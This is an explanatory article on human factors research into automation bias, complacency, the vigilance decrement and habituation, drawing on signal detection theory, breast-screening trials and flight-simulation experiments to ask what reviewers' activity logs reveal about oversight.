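# Automation bias in routine monitoring, and what review activity shows about human oversight

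## What are automation bias, complacency, vigilance decrement and habituation?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue or recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers study it alongside three related failings in people who monitor machines: automation complacency, the vigilance decrement and habituation. This research is part of human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, and goes back to experiments on watch-keeping in the 1940s. It covers pilots, plant operators and doctors, and lately also the people who approve what AI agents do. Many organisations now log how often such people open details, ask for evidence or reject an output. Whether a fall in that activity is a sign of weakening oversight depends on which of several possible problems is affecting the person.

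Suppose an operator is working the night shift at a water treatment plant. Her screen shows a status light for each pump, tank and chlorine level, and every light has been green for months. Tonight a dosing pump begins to fail, and the chlorine level in the water leaving the plant keeps falling.

Suppose no alarm covers a slow drift, so she has to spot the falling figure herself. She would probably have seen it in the first minutes of her watch. An hour in, she misses it, though she is still facing the screen and trying. This is the **vigilance decrement**, the decline in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on.

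The operator may also be fully alert but no longer checking. When the system was new, she drew a water sample by hand every two hours and compared it with the screen. The two always agreed, so she sampled less often and eventually stopped. **Automation complacency** means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. Nobody can check everything, and an operator who seldom tests a pump that almost never fails may be spending her time well. To call her complacent, we need to know more than how often she checked. We also need some idea of how often the system fails, how much harm a missed fault could do, and what else she had to do that night.

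Suppose an alarm at the works sounds, as it has thirty times this week because of a sticky sensor, and the operator silences it without reading the message. **Habituation** is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repetition. It differs from a considered decision to ignore the alarm, because a habituated operator no longer takes in the message and so has not judged that most of these alarms are false and this one can wait.

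In the last version, she reads the alarm carefully. The system's diagnosis is a faulty chlorine probe, so she sends someone to replace it, but the probe is fine. She shows **automation bias** by accepting the diagnosis without checking a flow meter, one screen away, that would have shown the pump was failing.

Two further terms describe the resulting errors. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not signal it, and a *commission error* is acting on an automated recommendation that is wrong. The needless new probe is a commission error. The unsampled water and the drifting figure that she failed to see are both omission errors, which shows that the same kind of error can have different causes. The silenced alarm fits neither definition, because the automation did signal the problem but she did not act on the signal. That case needs another pair of terms, compliance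 and reliance, which are explained after the theory behind most of the field's measurements.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people decide, on uncertain evidence, whether something is there. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* introduces it with a radiologist who looks for a tumour in a scan. If there is a tumour, reporting it is a *hit* and failing to report it is a *miss*. If there is no tumour, reporting one is a *false alarm* and reporting nothing is a *correct rejection*. In the review of automated systems, the hit rate is called the *catch rate*, the share of real errors that the reviewer detects.

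These outcomes depend on the person's *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell signal from noise, and separately on her *response criterion*, which is how much evidence she demands before she reports a problem. Suppose two radiologists with equal training and sensitivity look at the same scan. One fears missing a cancer and reports anything doubtful, while the other fears needless surgery and reports only what is clear. They will make different errors because their criteria differ.

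Each time a person looks at an item, they form an impression whose strength varies even when the item is the same. Over many sound items these strengths form a bell curve, and over many faulty items they form a second one, shifted towards stronger impressions. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of the curves. When d′ is 0, the person cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion is the strength of impression above which the person reports a problem.

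If d′ = 2, the averages for sound and faulty items lie two standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them favours neither answer. This cut-off is one standard deviation below the average faulty item. About 84% of a bell curve lies above such a point, so she scores 84% hits. It is also one standard deviation above the average sound item, which gives 16% false alarms. If she makes the cut-off one standard deviation stricter, it sits at the average faulty item. Half the faults then fall below it, so her hit rate drops to 50%, while false alarms drop to about 2%. Her hit rate falls because she requires more evidence before calling an item faulty, with no change in her eyesight or skill.

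Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use the same two curves with a cut-off half a unit on the lenient side, and get 93% hits and 31% false alarms. The table compares these cases with an operator whose sensitivity has dropped to d′ = 1 but whose cut-off has not moved. The last two columns apply the rates to 1,000 items, 10 of which are faulty (a *prevalence* of 1%).

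| Operator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught, of 10 | False reports, from 990 sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, lenient | 93% | 31% | 9.3 | 305 |
| d′ = 2, neutral | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 157 |
| d′ = 2, strict | 50% | 2% | 5 | 23 |
| d′ = 1, cut-off unmoved | 50% | 16% | 5 | 157 |

The neutral operator makes about 165 reports, including both correct and false ones. If she becomes stricter, she makes fewer than 30. If her sensitivity declines instead, she makes about 162, so a count of reports would not reveal the change. In both cases, she now misses half the faults. Lower sensitivity brings no benefit in return, but strictness spares her colleagues some 134 false reports in exchange for three or four more missed faults. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does.

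Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the decline is usually explained by a change in the inspectors' criterion for calling an item faulty. Remedies based on this explanation would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. In 1949, the finding that radiologists classified the same X-ray differently was thought disturbing and rather mysterious. It later emerged that differing criteria were partly to blame, and radiologists were instructed to go through all the images leniently and then re-examine the positive ones strictly.

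The hit rate alone cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. In an example from a McMaster University handout, a commission judged that doctors had handled 100 of 10,000 medical cases very badly, and patients sued in only 20 of those 100. Some critics concluded that people sue doctors too seldom, but they had looked only at hits and misses, not false alarms. If patients had also sued in 9,000 of the other 9,900 cases, there would have been 9,000 unfounded suits alongside the same 20.

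d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal distributions of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that these assumptions cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers, and that the equal-width assumption is particularly doubtful. A log of approvals and rejections contains only yes-or-no answers, so a sensitivity score computed from it is somewhat suspect.

### Compliance, reliance and the two "override rates"

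An alarm system gives the operator a second source of evidence besides her own judgment, and she can trust it in two ways. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished *compliance*, which is acting when an alert sounds, from *reliance*, which is not checking when none does. The operator who silences the alarm without reading it has a compliance problem. The one who stopped taking water samples relied too much on the alarm's silence.

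It makes sense to comply with a system to the extent that its alerts are usually real, and to rely on it to the extent that its silence usually means things are safe. A system can be good in one respect and poor in the other. If designers set an alarm to go off at the slightest irregularity, most of its alerts will be false, but its silence will be strong evidence of safety. If they set it to go off only on overwhelming evidence, each alert deserves immediate action, but silence is much weaker evidence of safety. This threshold is the machine's own criterion. An operator who has only a general feeling that the system is "good" or "bad" will therefore get either compliance or reliance wrong.

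People adjust to the quality of warnings, but not fully. The distinction first came up in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with help from a warning indicator whose validity varied. They partly adapted to its validity, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display they were judging.

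The term "override rate" has different meanings in research on alerts and research on AI oversight. In clinical research it is usually the share of alerts that doctors close without taking the advised action. In studies of AI oversight it is often the share of automated outputs that a reviewer refuses or changes. Calling the first the *dismissal rate* and the second the *rejection rate* avoids confusion. If a hospital's doctors dismiss 90% of drug warnings, they may not be reading them. The same concern arises when staff at a benefits office reject only 1% of automated decisions. Neither figure is enough to show a problem, because nearly all the warnings may have been irrelevant and nearly all the decisions correct. Finding out requires knowing how common real problems are.

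### Why monitoring falls to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how people end up with the job of monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate her out of the system. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave her the rest, an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about. A large part of it is watching whether the automation works.

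Bainbridge cited the early vigilance experiments to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore detect unlikely faults. Someone still has to notice when the alarm itself fails, and operators will not monitor it well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log is a common way to force their attention, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

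Bainbridge's deeper objection applies even to an alert operator. The company installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks her to check that the controller is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she cannot follow its decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the task in the first place, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it, which Bainbridge called camouflage. At the waterworks, a controller that senses too little chlorine will drive the failing pump harder, and the reading stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. When the operator finally has to take over, her skills have decayed from disuse and she has little sense of what the plant has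 been doing. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's argument is largely conceptual, and in one place it goes further than its evidence. She concludes from the vigilance decrement that such monitoring is "humanly impossible", but a fall in detection does not show that. Her point about competence does not depend on the half-hour limit, however, and it gets stronger as automation improves. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), whose title refers to hers, objects to treating human variability as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that few of the usual human factors solutions would work without that variability. An operator who wanders away from her screen, for example, may be the one who hears that a pump sounds wrong. This is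 a fair criticism of designs that treat the operator as a defective sensor, though it does not make her better at watching indicators that show normal operation.

### Are these really separate phenomena?

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, treating complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Earlier writers had explained automation bias as a special case of decision bias, a mental shortcut. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that it also depends on where attention goes. The operator who ordered the new probe went wrong because she never looked at the flow meter, not because she misjudged its reading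 against the diagnosis, much as she never drew the sample in the other story.

Their review also reports that complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. This distinguishes it from the vigilance decrement more clearly than the everyday meanings of the words do. An operator who has nothing to do but watch is exposed to the decrement, while one who also has three other jobs is exposed to complacency, because the system that never seems to fail is the obvious one to neglect.

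Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and they concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They offered the combined model as a heuristic framework for further research, not as an established mechanism. If the model is broadly right, a record of whether a reviewer opened the evidence is useful for studying automation bias, because evidence she never opened cannot have entered her decision. But a record that she opened it does not show that she considered it, just as Bainbridge's operators could fill in their logs without noticing the numbers they wrote down.

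## Why does attention fade when problems are rare?

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines began to miss them about 30 minutes into a watch, and those searching for aircraft began to miss them after about 45 minutes. These figures come from a short 1944 military report. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) warn that the report gives little detail of its methods and no number of participants. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published the experiment that most later research on vigilance builds on.

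### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's observers spent two hours watching a hand move round a clock-like dial in single steps, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the session, according to an account from National Academies Press. Mackworth recommended half-hour limits on work that demands constant vigilance. In other tasks the decline starts sooner, sometimes within five minutes, as McCarley and Yamani note in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*.

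*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes adds that amphetamines helped in the short term.

Later experiments showed in which tasks attention fades most. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had some people listen to bursts of noise and report when one contained a faint tone. Others listened to a stream of tones and reported when one was slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. People reported fewer signals over time in all four conditions, but their sensitivity fell only when the stream was fast and they had to remember the standard.

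In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled data from 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. Their results still matched Parasuraman's on the combination of speed and memory. When people had to compare physical signals with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to large at about one event a second.

There is weaker evidence that faint signals cause the decline. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory suggested in 1965 that sensitivity declines when the sensory judgement is difficult. *The vigilance decrement* rejects this as highly unlikely, because an earlier experiment had found the decline in both easy and hard versions of the same task. Whether the signal stays in view matters more. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over a watch if signals persist. The signals in Mackworth's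 task, double jumps of a clock hand, lasted only a moment.

### Overload, underload or loss of control?

The older view is that attention fades because tasks like watching a clock hand are too easy. Monotony lowers arousal, and attention drifts away from a task that hardly needs it. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe this as a withdrawal of supervisory attention caused by insufficient workload. In the modern version of this view, attention shifts to the person's own thoughts. People's minds wander more during easy tasks than difficult ones. Seli (2018) gives the accepted reason, which is that an easy task uses few mental resources, so the mind can wander without harming performance much.

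Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that monitoring is demanding and uses up the resources people need for processing information. People report more distress and less engagement after keeping watch, and these changes grow as the task gets harder. Grier (2003) likewise attributes failures of attention to a decline in resources, not in arousal. Helton and Russell (2015) insist that the resource theory concerns particular executive processes, those that direct and coordinate thought, not a general store of willpower.

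Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, propose that a control mechanism divides a person's resources between the task and private concerns according to the task's demands. On their account, attention fades because this control weakens as the watch goes on, not because the resources run out. More of the resources go to mind-wandering, although the task still needs them.

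Each account has trouble with some of the evidence. If monotony alone caused the decline, a faster stream of events should help, but it can make the loss of sensitivity worse. Depletion theory explains that result, but it doesn't easily explain why answering a telephone call restores attention, since a call is hardly a rest. A defender could reply that the call draws on different resources, but the theory rarely specifies the resources well enough to test this. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes depletion theory, the most popular account, as "at best a qualitative and vague model". The control account can accommodate both findings, partly because it borrows from each of its rivals.

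Part of the decrement may come from learning rather than a failure of attention. In 1978 A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and argued that observers begin a watch expecting more signals than come. As they learn the true rate, they report less often, until they make roughly as many reports as there are signals. This would show up as a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, with no loss of sensitivity.

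### What exactly declines?

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers detect fewer signals over time because they become less sensitive to them or because they apply a stricter criterion for reporting them. That year, two of the first studies to apply signal detection theory to vigilance reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, whose observers watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found a loss of sensitivity. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of the theory, reported that the criterion became stricter in nearly every experiment and that this change often accounted for the entire fall in detections. See's pooled analysis then shifted opinion back towards a loss of sensitivity.

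In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected that many apparent losses of sensitivity could be artefacts, because signals in modern vigilance tasks are often so easy to distinguish that people make almost no false alarms. Suppose the averages for signals and non-signals lie 3.5 standard deviations apart, and an observer's cut-off is one standard deviation below the average signal. She detects 84% of signals and makes about one false alarm in a block of 200 non-signals. If she raises her cut-off to the average signal, she detects 50% and makes no false alarms. Her sensitivity has not changed, but it appears to have declined because she detects far fewer signals and makes only about one fewer false alarm.

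To test the idea, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group's non-targets were all everyday objects, while the other group's also included animals without four legs, as lures to tempt people into false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures alone, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity no longer declined. Fraulini (2017) disputed both the theory and the method. *The vigilance decrement* partly supports the critics, because the 2016 paper leaves out much of the older literature and its title limits the claim to "modern" tasks.

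Both sides had left out a third possibility, that the observer's attention sometimes lapses. An observer who looks away or thinks about something else reports nothing for a while, so both her hits and her false alarms fall. In the usual calculation, such a lapse is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani separated the three mechanisms by using psychometric curves, which plot how often a person answers "signal" as the signals get stronger. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who is not attending will miss even the strongest signal. McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and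 found evidence of all three.

The sensitivity part of that result has held up poorly. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023) used the same method to reanalyse data from 553 people who had done a different task. An earlier analysis of those data had found a clear loss of sensitivity, but they attributed the decline to lapses and a stricter criterion instead. An online replication by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence for lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence for lower sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, had similar results.

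Current evidence suggests that people who have been watching for some time miss problems mostly because their attention lapses briefly or because they have become reluctant to report. But these studies use only a few laboratory tasks, and McCarley and Yamani worked on several of the studies, so Parasuraman's finding about fast streams and remembered standards may well still be right.

### Rare targets are missed from the start

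Rarity makes people miss targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs for a tool. People missed tools far more often when tools seldom appeared, which is known as the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the displays contain one.

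The contrast was even starker in a computer game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players may have missed some of the rare items because they had hardly ever seen them and didn't know what they looked like.

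People miss targets more often when they are rare, and the vigilance decrement does not fully explain this prevalence effect. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* kept the overall rate of targets constant and varied only which of two kinds was rarer. People missed more of the rarer kind, whereas a general decline in alertness would have affected both.

The two main explanations are that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target and that they give up the search sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces false alarms as well as hits, which suggests both. When people give up sooner, they miss targets they never looked at, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking evidence that many misses are of this kind. Some other misses come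 from haste, since people caught many of their own mistakes when experimenters let them take back their last answer.

Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven remedies. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, which suggests that early quitting was not the main problem. Detection improved only when they mixed in bursts of trials in which targets were common and gave feedback on those trials. This also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it had made people's criterion more lenient. The criterion therefore probably explains much of the effect, though not the misses in which people never looked at the target.

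A stricter criterion can be rational. The neutral operator in the earlier table, with a sensitivity of 2, caught 8.4 of 10 faults among 1,000 items but made 157 false reports. To make as few errors as possible, she would have to raise her cut-off until she caught only one fault in ten. She would then make about 10 errors, nine of them missed faults, instead of nearly 160. At a prevalence of 1%, the neutral cut-off is the right one only if a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a false report. A missed cancer or bomb may be that bad or worse. Observers who adjust for how rare targets are, but not for how much harm a miss would do, will end up too strict.

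### Does it happen in real breast screening?

In breast screening, cancers are rare and the sessions are long and repetitive. In England two specialists, known as readers, independently examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women. If attention fades over a batch, both readers will be least attentive to the same women, those at the end.

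Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy. The second reader went through the batch in reverse order, so that one of the two readers would be fresh for every woman. Software at 46 screening centres assigned each batch at random to the same order or the opposite order. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

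Having the two readers view the cases in opposite orders made no significant difference to cancer detection. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of the women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The researchers had hoped, based on earlier records, to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women. That is 0.05 percentage points, which is above the interval, so a benefit of that size is unlikely. The two readers also disagreed about equally often in both groups.

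This null result shows only that the remedy didn't work. Reversing the order could fail even if readers did tire, for example if both readers tended to miss the same difficult cancers no matter when they reached them. The researchers therefore also looked at individual readers in an unplanned analysis. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first, but the share of women whom a reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

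The trial's original analysis could not count cancers that both readers had missed, and a batch of 40 took only 20 to 30 minutes, about the time by which performance in laboratory tasks has usually stopped declining. The 2024 follow-up by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues addressed both limits. It used the trial's data to track readers as they examined up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours, and it included cancers that appeared within three years of screening. As readers went on, the share of cancers they caught did not change significantly, recalls fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

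These readers were spending a quarter less time on each woman and flagging 30% fewer women, with no measurable drop in the number of cancers they detected. Most of the drop in recalls was among healthy women. The readers' activity alone would have suggested that their performance was steadily declining, but the balance of their errors was improving.

Finding no measurable loss does not rule out a sizeable decline in detection, though the data do not suggest one. The estimated odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five further women, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, the lower limit would mean that the odds of detection fell by about a fifth.

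A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small decline. Over the first 100 cases, readers detected 0.2 fewer cancers and made 10 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women, so they avoided about 50 false recalls for each cancer they no longer detected. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter. English readers may have started out so lenient that the women they stopped recalling had only minimal signs of cancer, while the same shift in Norway led readers to detect fewer cancers. This explanation fits the laboratory evidence for a changing criterion, but the two populations also differed in risk, and the Norwegian data did not include missed cancers.

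The English trial can't show whether rarity causes misses, because cancer was about equally rare throughout. A stable catch rate can still be too low from the first case onwards. Among the women in the follow-up, screening detected cancer in 8,761, and another 2,046 developed symptoms of it within three years, though some of those cancers will have grown after the mammogram. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe estimated that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. He based this on a hospital study that used a specially chosen set of cases.

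The results also don't show that readers can work indefinitely. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones affected 2% of images from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A much larger study, of 2.9 million examinations, also linked long shifts and heavy workloads to more major discrepancies. Tiredness at the end of a long day differs from the decline that Mackworth measured within half an hour.

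The conditions of the work probably explain much of the contrast with Mackworth's clock. A mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the radiologist wants, she takes breaks when she chooses, and she has to reach a decision on every woman. When 22 airport screeners examined baggage images containing simulated threats, there was little sign of a decrement at low and medium rates of presentation, but one developed at the high rate. The waterworks operator's figure also stays on her screen, but she can look at it all night without ever having to decide whether it is normal.

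## Why do people stop checking a system that usually works?

Most operators have more than one task. A pilot, for example, has to monitor the engines while flying the aircraft, and each check takes time away from flying. In the early 1990s, Parasuraman set out to measure how much people neglect an automated task when they have other tasks to do.

### The flight simulation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people worked at a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment they had three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, switched pumps to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for faults. They did the first two jobs by hand, while software handled the gauges.

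Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described this main experiment, which involved 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults, each of which moved a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

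For one group, the software's reliability stayed the same throughout. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of the group and nine (56%) for the other half. For a second group, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers asked everyone to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

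The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block on, the group whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant-reliability group stayed low. Both groups had detected faults at similarly high rates when they did all three jobs by hand, so the constant-reliability group could do the task. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

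Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults per block or seven. People neglected the gauges even when the software missed nearly half the faults, as long as it did so at a steady rate. With so few participants, the study could have failed to detect a moderate difference, but the result does not fit the simple idea that people stop checking because a system is very good.

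Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would detect more failures when a system's reliability varied. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's concept of *premature cognitive commitment*, the idea that a person settles on a view of a device when first encountering it and holds that view more firmly each time the device behaves the same way. The result is consistent with this idea, but detection rates are only indirect evidence of what people believed.

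In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. The faults were therefore visible enough, and half an hour was not too long to watch for them. People missed faults in the main experiment because the other two jobs competed for their attention. This is consistent with an earlier experiment using a simulated air traffic display, in which participants were no worse at spotting conflicts that a computer aid had missed than at spotting the same conflicts without an aid.

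### The first failure

People tend to miss or mishandle an automated system's first failure more often than later ones, a pattern called the **first-failure effect**. Until the system fails, all of an operator's experience suggests she doesn't need to check it, and the first failure is her first strong evidence that she does.

A long run of successes is weaker evidence that a system is reliable than most people would think. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 items has a 37% chance of getting through its first 1,000 without a failure. An operator who has watched such a run may conclude that the system never fails, though she hasn't seen enough items to know that.

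The 1993 experiment provided little evidence about this effect because its participants met several failures in every block. An average over many failures will look better than performance on the first, which may be the only failure an operator ever faces at a plant where the equipment fails once in five years. Researchers can imitate this situation by staging a single failure per person, but each person then supplies only one hit or miss, so the estimate is rough unless many people take part.

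### Reliability, workload and expertise in later work

Later experiments have mostly found that the level of reliability matters too. In one, people caught more failures when the software was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. In two others, people flew manually while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. Their monitoring was severely impaired when the system was about as reliable as real equipment, and it got worse as they gained experience with the system. The software in the 1992 report missed at least one fault in eight, which no airline would accept, so the later results are a better guide to real cockpits.

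People also monitor an automated task less well when it is complicated. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three jobs at a time and afterwards asked people which small irregularities they had noticed in it. People reported half of those in the tracking task but only a quarter of those in fuel management, the most complex job. They may have noticed others but forgotten them before they were asked. Parasuraman and Riley add that monitoring also depends on how clearly a display indicates the state of the automation, which designers control directly. The green "OK" light in the simulation was a very poor indicator because it stayed on when the software had missed a fault.

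*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reported that expertise gives little protection against complacency. Experts have seen the system work more often than novices have, and the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener wrote in 1981 that experience, training and knowledge themselves contribute to complacency.

The evidence on workload is more mixed than the 1993 results suggest. Casner and Schooler (2015) studied pilots doing airline-style monitoring and found that interruptions could make them miss events, but that uninterrupted pilots let their minds wander. According to UC Santa Barbara, these uninterrupted pilots admitted to thoughts unrelated to the flight up to half the time, and pilots in the study missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were meant to monitor. The 25% figure covers the whole study, so it does not isolate the effect of mind-wandering. Still, removing an operator's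 other duties will not necessarily make her watch the automation. The gauges in the main laboratory task produced a fault every 38 seconds on average, and a quiet flight offers much less to hold a pilot's attention.

### Is it complacency or sensible sampling?

Calling an operator complacent is a criticism. An old NASA manual for coding aircraft incidents defined complacency partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Anyone who makes this criticism therefore has to show that the operator's assumption was unjustified, and a missed fault alone is not enough to show that.

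The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000, warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They argued that an operator with several instruments can look at each one exactly as often as she should and still miss a fault that comes and goes between two looks. To show that she was complacent, a researcher needs to know how often she looked and how often she should have looked, and a detection rate doesn't provide either figure.

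John Senders, an American researcher, devised a way to calculate how often a person should check an instrument. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) starts from the fact that people cannot look in two directions at once. Someone monitoring several dials has to check them in turn, and the faster a dial changes, the sooner she needs to check it again. A theorem from communications engineering gives the minimum rate. If the fastest component of a signal repeats *W* times a second, an observer must sample the signal at least 2*W* times a second to reconstruct it.

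In the flight simulation's tracking task, for example, the fastest component of the disturbance that moved the target had a frequency of 0.064 cycles a second. An observer who only wanted to follow that disturbance would need to look 0.128 times a second, or about once every eight seconds. If the fastest component took 100 seconds to repeat, one look every 50 seconds would be enough. On this model, an observer never needs to check a dial that doesn't move, and a highly reliable automated system can seem much like such a dial.

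People do behave roughly in this way. Senders had five people watch six dials, and the number of glances at each dial rose linearly with the range of frequencies in its pointer's movement, or roughly, with the pointer's speed. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter) lists this relationship among his key findings. But Senders had not recorded where the pointers stood when people looked at them, so Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated and extended the experiment with modern eye-tracking equipment in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018).

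A sensible observer returns sooner to a dial whose pointer was close to its limit when she last looked. Senders and colleagues had already included this in an extended version of their theory. They also used the mathematics of queues to describe what happens when two instruments need attention at once and one has to wait, which can overload even an observer who follows the best possible plan.

In the simulation, a gauge fault that the software had missed lasted ten seconds, so a person had to glance at the gauges at least every ten seconds to be certain of catching every one. Someone who glanced every 30 seconds would catch about a third, even if one glance was always enough to notice a fault. With the more reliable software, checking every ten seconds meant 60 glances per block to catch two missed faults, and each glance interrupted a joystick task that also needed frequent attention. Whether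 that was worthwhile depended on how bad a missed fault was compared with a drifting target. The instructions were to concentrate on the target, and they didn't specify how bad either problem was.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes the missing standard. It rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in this kind of flight simulation, then compares people's monitoring in earlier data with the most efficient strategy. People who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to make them less so. This is good evidence that they did not become steadily more neglectful, although they may still have checked too little.

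We also can't assume that people sample well whenever they are free to choose. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly fluctuating signal and compared them with an optimal strategy. The participants departed from the strategy in consistent ways, and tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when it called for them. Predicting a signal is a different task from monitoring a machine, so the result is only indirectly relevant to the objection.

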